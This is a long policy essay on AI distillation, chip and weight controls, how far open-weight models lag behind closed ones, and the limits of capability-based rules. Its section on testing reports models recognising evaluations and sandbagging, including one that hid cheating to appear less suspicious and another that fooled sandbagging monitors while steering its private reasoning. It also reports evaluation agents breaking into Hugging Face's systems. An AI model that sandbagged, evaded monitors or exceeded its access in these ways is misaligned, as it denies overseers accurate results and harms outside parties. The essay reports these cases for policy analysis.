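The US Treasury claims to have found watermarks of American models in Chinese ones. If it means statistical watermarks, this would be much stronger evidence of how a particular model was trained than anything in the agencies' advisory. But nobody can reliably detect such a watermark without the key, so the Treasury would have needed help from the American company that created it. Anthropic doesn't mention a watermark in its February list of evidence or among the defences it described in September. The watermark might have come from OpenAI or Google, or the officials may be using the word loosely for things like a model that gives its name as Claude.

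An outsider could judge the claim by knowing which models the Treasury tested, whether it had their weights, how many words it counted and how often the same test gave a match on models that could not have been distilled. The number of models matters because officials who tested a hundred models that had not been distilled, with a 1% false-match rate, should expect one false match. The Treasury could publish these facts without revealing the key. It could also give the key in confidence to an independent laboratory, which could repeat the test on published weights.

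### What the law could do with the proof

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Chinese officials said the same to the Commerce Department at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, defending it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but, according to AsiaOne, made no concrete commitments. So even perfect proof that Kimi learned from Claude would not establish that the distillation was unlawful.

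The most direct claim is for breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that adversarial distillation often involves breaking such terms. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. If a proxy service opened the account, Anthropic's contract is with the proxy, and SenseTime may never have agreed to the terms. Damages are also hard to win. Many distillers pay for the answers, so Anthropic's real loss is the future business a rival takes, and it would have to show how much of that business the rival gained by distilling Claude. Anthropic would then have to enforce any American judgment against a company in China.

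Lawyers may have a stronger case over how the distillers got access. Paying with stolen cards and using stolen credentials is fraud whether or not anybody trained a model. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had forwarded users' conversations containing names, email addresses and company secrets, which it thinks probably broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms. European regulators could pursue this without knowing which models were distilled from which. They would need records of where the data went, which Anthropic has.

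Sanctions require less proof than a lawsuit, because officials rather than a court decide whether the evidence is good enough. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese model developers, as SiliconANGLE reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Sanctions could cut a developer off from American customers, banks and cloud services. They would apply to the company rather than to one model, so the developer couldn't escape them by training a new one. But the lower standard of proof makes mistakes like the dates in the September advisory more dangerous. A company that had only used public data or gpt-oss could be sanctioned with little chance to respond.

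Congress is also considering bills on distillation, and their effect will depend on what officials have to prove. A law against obtaining outputs through false accounts would be fairly easy to apply using records companies already keep. It would miss developers who buy transcripts from others, unless it also covered people who knowingly receive them. A law against models trained on such outputs would reach those developers, but officials would need a test of descent that works on distilled models, and developers could try to erase the evidence before release.

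If officials proved that a model was distilled from another, they could order the developer to delete it, a remedy the FTC has used in other cases. That could work against a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and does business in the United States. It would come too late for a model whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K2.

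## How much time the controls buy

Nobody can delete the public copies of Kimi K2, but a control that kept a model like it off the internet for another year might still have been worthwhile, because governments and companies could have spent that year preparing. This is the best reply to the argument that artifact-based controls fail. Its strength depends on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

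### A formula for the delay

Suppose re-deriving a capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. Someone with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years. If C is $100 million, B is $1 million and g is 3, the delay is 4.2 years. If distillation cuts the starting cost tenfold, the delay falls to 2.1 years.

All three inputs are uncertain. C should include salaries and failed attempts. B depends on whom the control is meant to stop. In this example, someone with $10,000 would wait 8.4 years and a government with $100 million wouldn't wait at all. A tenfold error in C or B changes the wait by 2.1 years.

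The value of g combines better algorithms with cheaper chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 2.8 a year for algorithms and 1.4 for chips, which multiply to about 3.9. Those figures come from older studies, and the estimates Barnett cites for algorithms alone run from 3 to 60. The last two rows below multiply Barnett's range by the same 1.4 for chips.

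| Assumption | g | Delay | Delay after a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.9 | 3.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Low end of Barnett's range | 4.2 | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| High end of Barnett's range | 84 | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |

On these estimates, a group with $1 million would wait one to three and a half years, or half as long if distillation saves as much as assumed.

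Even that estimate is probably too long, because the formula assumes that each group has to re-derive the capability itself. A group with $1 million can instead download weights from a richer developer, so its wait depends on the richest developer willing to release them. If that developer has $50 million and g is 3.9, the wait is about six months. The $50 million is illustrative, but six months is close to the gaps that testers have measured.

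### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures the general gap between open-weight and leading models with an index that combines many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months in its earlier study covering 2023 to 2025.

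Two government bodies run their own tests of how far models trail the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for that newer Chinese model.

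Epoch AI has also measured the gap in hacking, according to a summary in its *Open-weight models*. In August 2025, it published an estimate of the gap for models small enough to run on a single gaming chip, and that estimate may be out of date.

| Tester and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
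| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI put the gap in hacking at 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025 and had found a smaller gap by July, but Epoch AI's October figure is near the top of AISI's newer range. The two organisations use different tests.

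The gaming chip costs less than $2,500. Larger open models don't fit on one. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, for example, has about 750 billion weights, which would take up 750 gigabytes at one byte each. But a criminal can rent bigger machines, and running a model is cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The price per token at a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. So the main advantage of running a model at home is probably privacy, since a company that rents out chips keeps records of its customers.

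### Why the figures disagree

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may be too low.

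The gap also varies by skill. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking of text answers, which is based on users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, the British and American testers reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. The hacking result matters much more for judging the risk of cyberattacks.

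The estimated gap also depends on the statistical criterion for catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If it required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap would be six months instead of four.

All these measurements give the age of the closed models that open ones can now match, not the time open models will need to match today's best. yaroslavvb (*How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open model will reach that score. AISI likewise cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden improvement in hacking that closed models made in April 2026.

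The comparisons may understate the delay because they start when a closed model becomes available for testing, and a company may have had the capability internally for months before that. AISI's estimate could also overstate it, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. For planning against cyberattacks, four to eight months is a reasonable estimate, and two months would be too pessimistic.

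### Holding back GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but at first released only a much smaller version because it worried about misuse such as fake news. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the full model. They had followed OpenAI's published description and built a similar dataset, so this was closer to independent discovery than to distillation. OpenAI released the original in November.

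Withholding the weights therefore gained about six months. Gundlach and colleagues cite a training cost of $25,000 to $50,000 for GPT-2, which many universities and companies could already afford in 2019. The formula would have predicted no delay for them, because it counts only the time until the price falls, not the time needed to reproduce the model.

OpenAI used the time before GPT-2's full release to study how to detect the model's writing and to let outside researchers examine it. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But nobody can tell whether the staged release prevented harm or whether GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

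The risks were clearer with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, that it would restrict access to the model, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Vs. GPT-5.5*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and *How good is Mythos?* concludes that the two models tied on all of AISI's hacking evaluations. Epoch AI recounts that when no disaster followed GPT-5.5's launch, some sceptics took this as a sign that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos.

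The two models performed differently on some tests. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known software flaws, and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a set of hacking-competition challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, found that Mythos led on six of nine overlapping tests, but called the comparison imprecise.

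Sixteen days sounds like almost no delay, but OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where it could block dangerous requests and close accounts. An attacker who wanted to avoid that supervision needed an open-weight model of similar ability. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3, which Moonshot planned to publish that month, had not reached that level:

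| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

More than three months after Anthropic's announcement, open models were still well short of the leading closed ones. But K3 was already dangerous to weakly defended networks. In a simulated network with no active defenders, it completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

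Epoch AI estimates that by October the best open model, GLM-5.3, had caught up with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview around that earlier time, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos or only the models just before it.

### The slowdown of November 2026

The gap between open and closed models doesn't show how much delay each control causes. If American companies published their weights, there would be no gap, so keeping weights private clearly matters. But chip rules and defences against distillation could each add months to the gap or nothing at all. A case where a particular control made a developer miss its own schedule would be better evidence.

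The Business Times reported on November 26, 2026 that Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights that it had planned to release that month. A person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American restrictions on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

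Taken at face value, this suggests that the distillation safeguards contributed to a delay of about a month, and that the computing restrictions could add up to three months or more. The evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed people, and large training projects often run late for other reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If that is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 overstates how much capability the controls held back.

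The restrictions took effect on November 19 and require licences that limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot lost all such access, the time between its major releases could double, as the company fears. If each release matched the closed frontier of four months earlier, the gap would start at four months and grow until the next release. Doubling the time between releases from six months to twelve would then raise the average gap from seven months to ten and the peak from ten to sixteen. Another developer could narrow the gap by releasing a model in between, but only if it had enough chips.

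### Why chips are harder to replace than files

Chips are harder to copy than model weights. A distiller can learn from a model's answers without having its weights, and anyone who has the weights file can copy it many times. A chip can do only a limited amount of work, and each additional one has to be manufactured. Access to chips is also easier to withdraw, because a cloud company can stop renting them out, while a developer can't recall weights it has published.

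Chip controls therefore restrict something a rival needs to re-derive a model. A rule that doubles a developer's computing costs doubles C in the formula, which adds ln(2)/ln(g) years, or about six months when g is 3.9. A rule that makes the necessary chips unavailable at any price could add much more time.

Blocking distillation makes chip controls more effective, because a rival that can't distill needs more computing power. Chip controls also limit the gains from distillation, because a rival with few chips can make less use of any answers it does collect. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, and no defence on an American company's servers will prevent that.

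Chip controls also work better against large projects than small ones. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. They could delay developers working on the next Kimi model, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from running the current one.

### Who gains when costs fall

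Falling costs help rich developers as well as poor ones. In their 2023 paper on compute efficiency, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which gives each developer better performance for the same spending. If costs fall fourfold, a group with $1 million can build what used to cost $4 million, but a company with $1 billion can build what would have cost $4 billion.

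The largest developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that these developers should test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so governments can prepare before they spread. On this view, a control that only delays their spread can still be useful, because someone responsible may see the danger first.

Gundlach and colleagues agree that the richest developers stay ahead but argue that their advantage eventually shrinks. Their model compares a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with someone who always spends $1,000 on training. Both start at $1,000 and benefit from the same better algorithms and chips. With their figures, the difference in prediction error after t years is approximately

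ΔL = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The difference peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, when the leader uses more than 300,000 times as much compute. By then, each further improvement in prediction takes so much compute that even a very large increase adds little. The paper calls the period when large developers have a big advantage a "governance window", during which rules can target a few companies, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models.

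A small difference in prediction error can still matter a great deal, particularly between attackers and defenders. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks that require several correct steps. K3's results fit this, since it tied a leading model on Arena but could not complete a full exploit on ExploitBench. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn new skills through reinforcement learning instead of imitating human text, and most of the recent progress in hacking may have come from reinforcement learning.

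The two papers differ on how long the leader's advantage lasts, but both imply that any fixed dangerous capability will become affordable. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a defender such as a hospital, even with the newest model, might be only slightly better at finding flaws than an attacker with last year's model, and the attacker needs to find only one.

### What people do with the time

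Toner wants to use the delay as an "adaptation buffer" and objects to controls that try to indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading. She compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where they need less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard the large stockpiles at first, but eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a weapon, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land. Controls on AI would similarly have to cover more people each year while becoming less effective.

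Toner does support limited measures that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time. Better forecasting also lengthens it, without restricting anyone. If testers can tell that models will soon help novices make a known pathogen, work on defences can begin before any model does so. She thought this point had already arrived when she wrote.

Some of the defences Toner suggests don't involve AI. For cyberattacks, governments could help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security and plan for recovery. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build factories that can quickly expand vaccine production. She offers these as illustrations rather than expert recommendations. She also warns that the buffer could be too short if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique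 suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

The value of a delay depends on when defensive work starts. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, and an open model can exploit that software six months after the first closed model could. If the hospitals start when the closed model appears, they are exposed for 12 months, and another six months of delay would halve that. If they start only when the open model appears, they are exposed for 18 months however long the delay was. The delay would still postpone the harm, and some hospitals might replace the software in the meantime for other reasons.

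Software companies have already had some warning. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Withholding Mythos Preview alone couldn't protect those users. Releasing updates sooner after the fixes become public would give attackers less time.

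There is little sign so far of a general increase in harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring, but a poll of individuals can easily miss attacks on companies and governments, and Fable 5 is a closed model with safeguards.

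*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that adaptation should complement limits on what AI systems can do, not replace them. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put more weight on resilience, because its defences are spread across society while nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience now, they may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

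## Capability-based rules and whether capability can be measured

Building resilience takes years, and artifact-based controls may delay the spread of a capability by only months. A rule based on what a model can do would not lapse in the same way, because it would apply to any re-derived model with the dangerous skill. But someone has to measure the skill first, which has become harder as models have improved.

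### The parts of a capability-based rule

A complete capability-based rule specifies a capability, a test for it, a threshold score, a duty for developers whose models reach that score, and a schedule for retesting. For example, a regulator could require developers to run each new model ten times against a standard simulated company network. If the model took over the network at least five times, the developer would have to guard the weights and vet users who wanted help with hacking. The developer would repeat the test every six months and after every major update. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the two best closed models completed six and seven attacks out of ten, so this rule would have covered them but not Kimi K3, which completed one.

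The leading companies' frameworks leave some of these parts open. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. The most familiar one covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. But Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

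Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter in their wording. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In February 2026 it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

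OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to having a pass mark. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for automated tests beforehand, and a group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence and can order a deeper investigation. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, so the voluntary thresholds are starting to matter for legal compliance.

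Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert level below each one to give itself time to respond. In August 2025 it reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The broadest legal rule of this kind is the European Commission's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also cover the number of weights, the dataset, the training compute and the number of users, so a designation "by capability" can rest partly on facts about the artifact.

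| Part of the rule | Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI, Critical level in hacking | EU, designation by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack, without human help | Matching the most advanced models in capability or impact |
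| Test | Not fixed in advance | Automated tests and, where needed, expert studies | Seven criteria |
| Pass mark | A judgement | Indicative scores, then a judgement | A judgement |
| Duty | Maintain safeguards against misuse and theft | Halt development until suitable safeguards are specified | Evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| Retesting | Risk report every three to six months | Any release or change that could plausibly reach the level | Provider can request reassessment after six months |

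OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. A voluntary capability-based rule can therefore loosen because a capability has appeared elsewhere, which is also why artifact-based controls fail.

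### Applying the rule to Acorn

The training compute of Acorn, the hypothetical 30-billion-weight student from the section on compute thresholds, is about 4% of the EU's threshold. If its maker used all 50 billion tokens of Oak's answers to teach it computer security, and it then took over the simulated network in six of ten attempts, the invented rule would cover it. Regulators would not have to prove that Oak was the teacher, and they could ignore another student that had learned from Oak only how to fill in tax forms. A compute threshold could not separate those two students, and neither could a rule about descent.

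The rule would still miss Acorn if nobody ran the test. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks cover only their own models, and Acorn's maker may not have a framework. A legislature could require every developer to test, but hundreds of models had already passed 10²³ operations by the end of 2024. Good tests are also expensive to create. The WMDP datasets and tests cost nearly as much to create as Acorn cost to train. Once a test exists, though, developers can share it.

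The rule would also miss skills it doesn't name and skills Acorn gains later. If Acorn's maker published the weights after a score of four out of ten, a stranger could fine-tune the model until it scored six. The rule could require the stranger to retest the model, but to enforce this, a regulator would have to know the modified copy existed.

OpenAI's framework still uses a model's descent to limit the number of tests. If a model is below the High level, versions that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no further safeguards, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly. This is sensible for most small variants, but riskier for a distilled model that gets extra training in one subject, because it might surpass the original in that subject.

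### Tests that find too little

A model can score below its actual ability when testers fail to draw out its best performance, which researchers call under-elicitation. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Without access to the public internet, Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

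OpenAI's own experts tested Astra on a hardened browser, giving it web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some normal protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The targets differed from Irregular's, so we can't tell how much the extra tools and time contributed. But a regulator who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra below the Critical level, which OpenAI decided it had reached.

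Smaller differences in testing can also change the outcome. In OpenAI's distillation experiment, changing only the token budget raised one student model's ExploitBench score from 13.6% to 36.0%. A rule covering models that score above 25% would apply to that student or not depending on the token budget the tester chose.

OpenAI tries to match what an attacker would do. It tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, gives them the best available tools and may fine-tune them if it plans to publish the weights. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers don't always meet this standard. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques such as choosing the best of several attempts.

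Chance adds further error when tests are small. A model that truly succeeds half the time would fall short of five out of ten in 38% of tests. Repeated failure also proves less than it might seem to. If a model fails n independent attempts, its true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's set. If each counts as one attempt, Astra's success rate on such challenges could be as high as 35%. Even after a hundred attempts with no successes, the rate could be 3%, which is enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

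### Tools and training added later

Even a careful test can go out of date without anyone changing the weights, because models increasingly gain capability during use, as Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training*. Testers can give a model the best tools available at the time, but not tools developed later.

Further training can have an even larger effect. In OpenAI's distillation experiment, a test just before the light reinforcement learning would have missed most of each student model's final ability on SEC-bench Pro.

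Retesting can deal with this as long as the developer controls the model. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic retested after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements made after the main training. It had previously allowed three months, but found that this led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release, so it has to try the likely fine-tuning beforehand, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

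### Models that recognise or fail tests on purpose

Some models recognise that they are in a test. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts from tests of that model's behaviour. The tests were different, so the figures don't show that Astra is more likely to recognise a test.

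Recognising a hacking test doesn't lower a model's score if the model still tries its best. The danger for a capability-based rule is deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. *Overview* describes an apparent case in which Mythos Preview used leaked answers to train unfairly accurate models, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious". It seems to have been hiding its cheating rather than a dangerous skill, but the same behaviour in a safety test would make the result misleading.

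OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could underperform strategically without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. The company gave no success rate, but it measured a related skill, following instructions about how to write private reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then gave the correct answer. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal that it is holding back.

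Astra was instructed to sandbag in these experiments, so they don't show that it does so without instruction. They still matter for regulation because a developer could give a similar instruction. If a rule imposed expensive duties on any model that completed five attacks, a company could tell or train its model to stop at four.

Testers can use fine-tuning to counter sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the abilities back. Testers need permission to train the model and someone who can produce good demonstrations. When they can't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI's framework allows them to assume a cautious upper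 limit on the model's ability.

### When models reach the top of the scale

A test can't separate models that all get full marks. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026), so those evaluations no longer helped to rule out the next level of autonomy. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for proof that the threshold had been crossed.

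ExploitBench became saturated within months. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's tests earlier in 2026. By September, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI had changed the scoring slightly, and it suspected that memory had helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another from 2024 and used that instead.

OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. So the inflated score had not misled OpenAI about how Astra compared with its predecessor. But the new test will also go out of date, since later models can learn about those 20 flaws in training. A legislature that wrote a particular benchmark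 and pass mark into a statute would have to keep replacing them.

Saturated tests can still clear weaker models. If Acorn failed an easy hacking test despite good tools and many attempts, regulators would have a reasonable basis for not restricting it. A full score from Astra shows only that it needs a harder test.

Some capabilities are hard to benchmark. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If better algorithms and more computing normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company also can't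 confirm that progress has doubled in speed until the doubling is under way.

OpenAI tests the same area more directly. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, below the company's indicative score for the High level. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

### From a test score to real harm

Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of how much harm a model could cause. In ExploitBench, testers give the model a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. A real attacker also has to find a target that hasn't installed the patch and avoid being noticed. In Irregular's smaller challenges, Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and attacking simulated networks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. Astra might therefore be most dangerous to organisations that don't monitor their networks closely.

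The gap between test scores and practical ability is clearer in biology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) gave models and expert virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. These scores don't show whether a novice with a chatbot could work like a specialist.

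*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested something closer to that. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people in either group completed the core set that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and the models were from mid-2025.

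A rule based on a threshold score on the virology questions would have restricted o3 because of a danger that the trial could not detect. A rule based on such trials would have been slower, since a study that takes months ends after newer models have appeared. Question sets are probably better for triggering precautions that impose little burden, and trials for deciding whether to keep burdensome ones.

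### Testing a model before it exists

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it, but they can't test the model's capabilities until some version of it exists. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures that followed, including encryption for the weights, isolated test environments and a pause on work that didn't meet the new standards. Anyone trying to steal an earlier version of Astra in July would have faced weaker protection.

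Testing a model's capabilities can itself be dangerous. During a hacking evaluation earlier that summer, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Developers have to contain a model during testing, before they know how capable it is. A compute threshold could require containment before testing begins, whereas a rule triggered by the test result would take effect too late.

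OpenAI was also still working out what the Critical level required. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later.

Defenders of capability-based rules reply that developers can test unfinished versions of a model and predict what the finished one will be able to do. OpenAI's framework provides for tests during development when forecasts suggest a severe risk. Under its original policy, Anthropic aimed for a buffer large enough that a model would not cross a capability threshold even with six times more effective compute.

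Such predictions are difficult because steady improvement in each step can produce a sudden improvement in the whole task. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p³². At p = 0.80 that is less than 0.1%, and at p = 0.95 it is 19%. This calculation ignores the fact that real models can sometimes recover from a failed step. A tester who measured only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden rise. Measuring the individual steps gives earlier warning.

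Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It had been relying on rough estimates, which it thought adequate while capabilities grew smoothly. Tests during development did help with Astra. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 and strengthened the safeguards before releasing the model in September.

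Testing during training would help much less with Acorn. Acorn's training on Oak's answers takes 9 × 10²¹ operations, about 2% of its total. A hundred A100 chips could do that in just over three days at their rated speed. A test at the end of ordinary training might therefore find no dangerous skill, even though Acorn could gain one within a week.

### Screening DNA by sequence or by function

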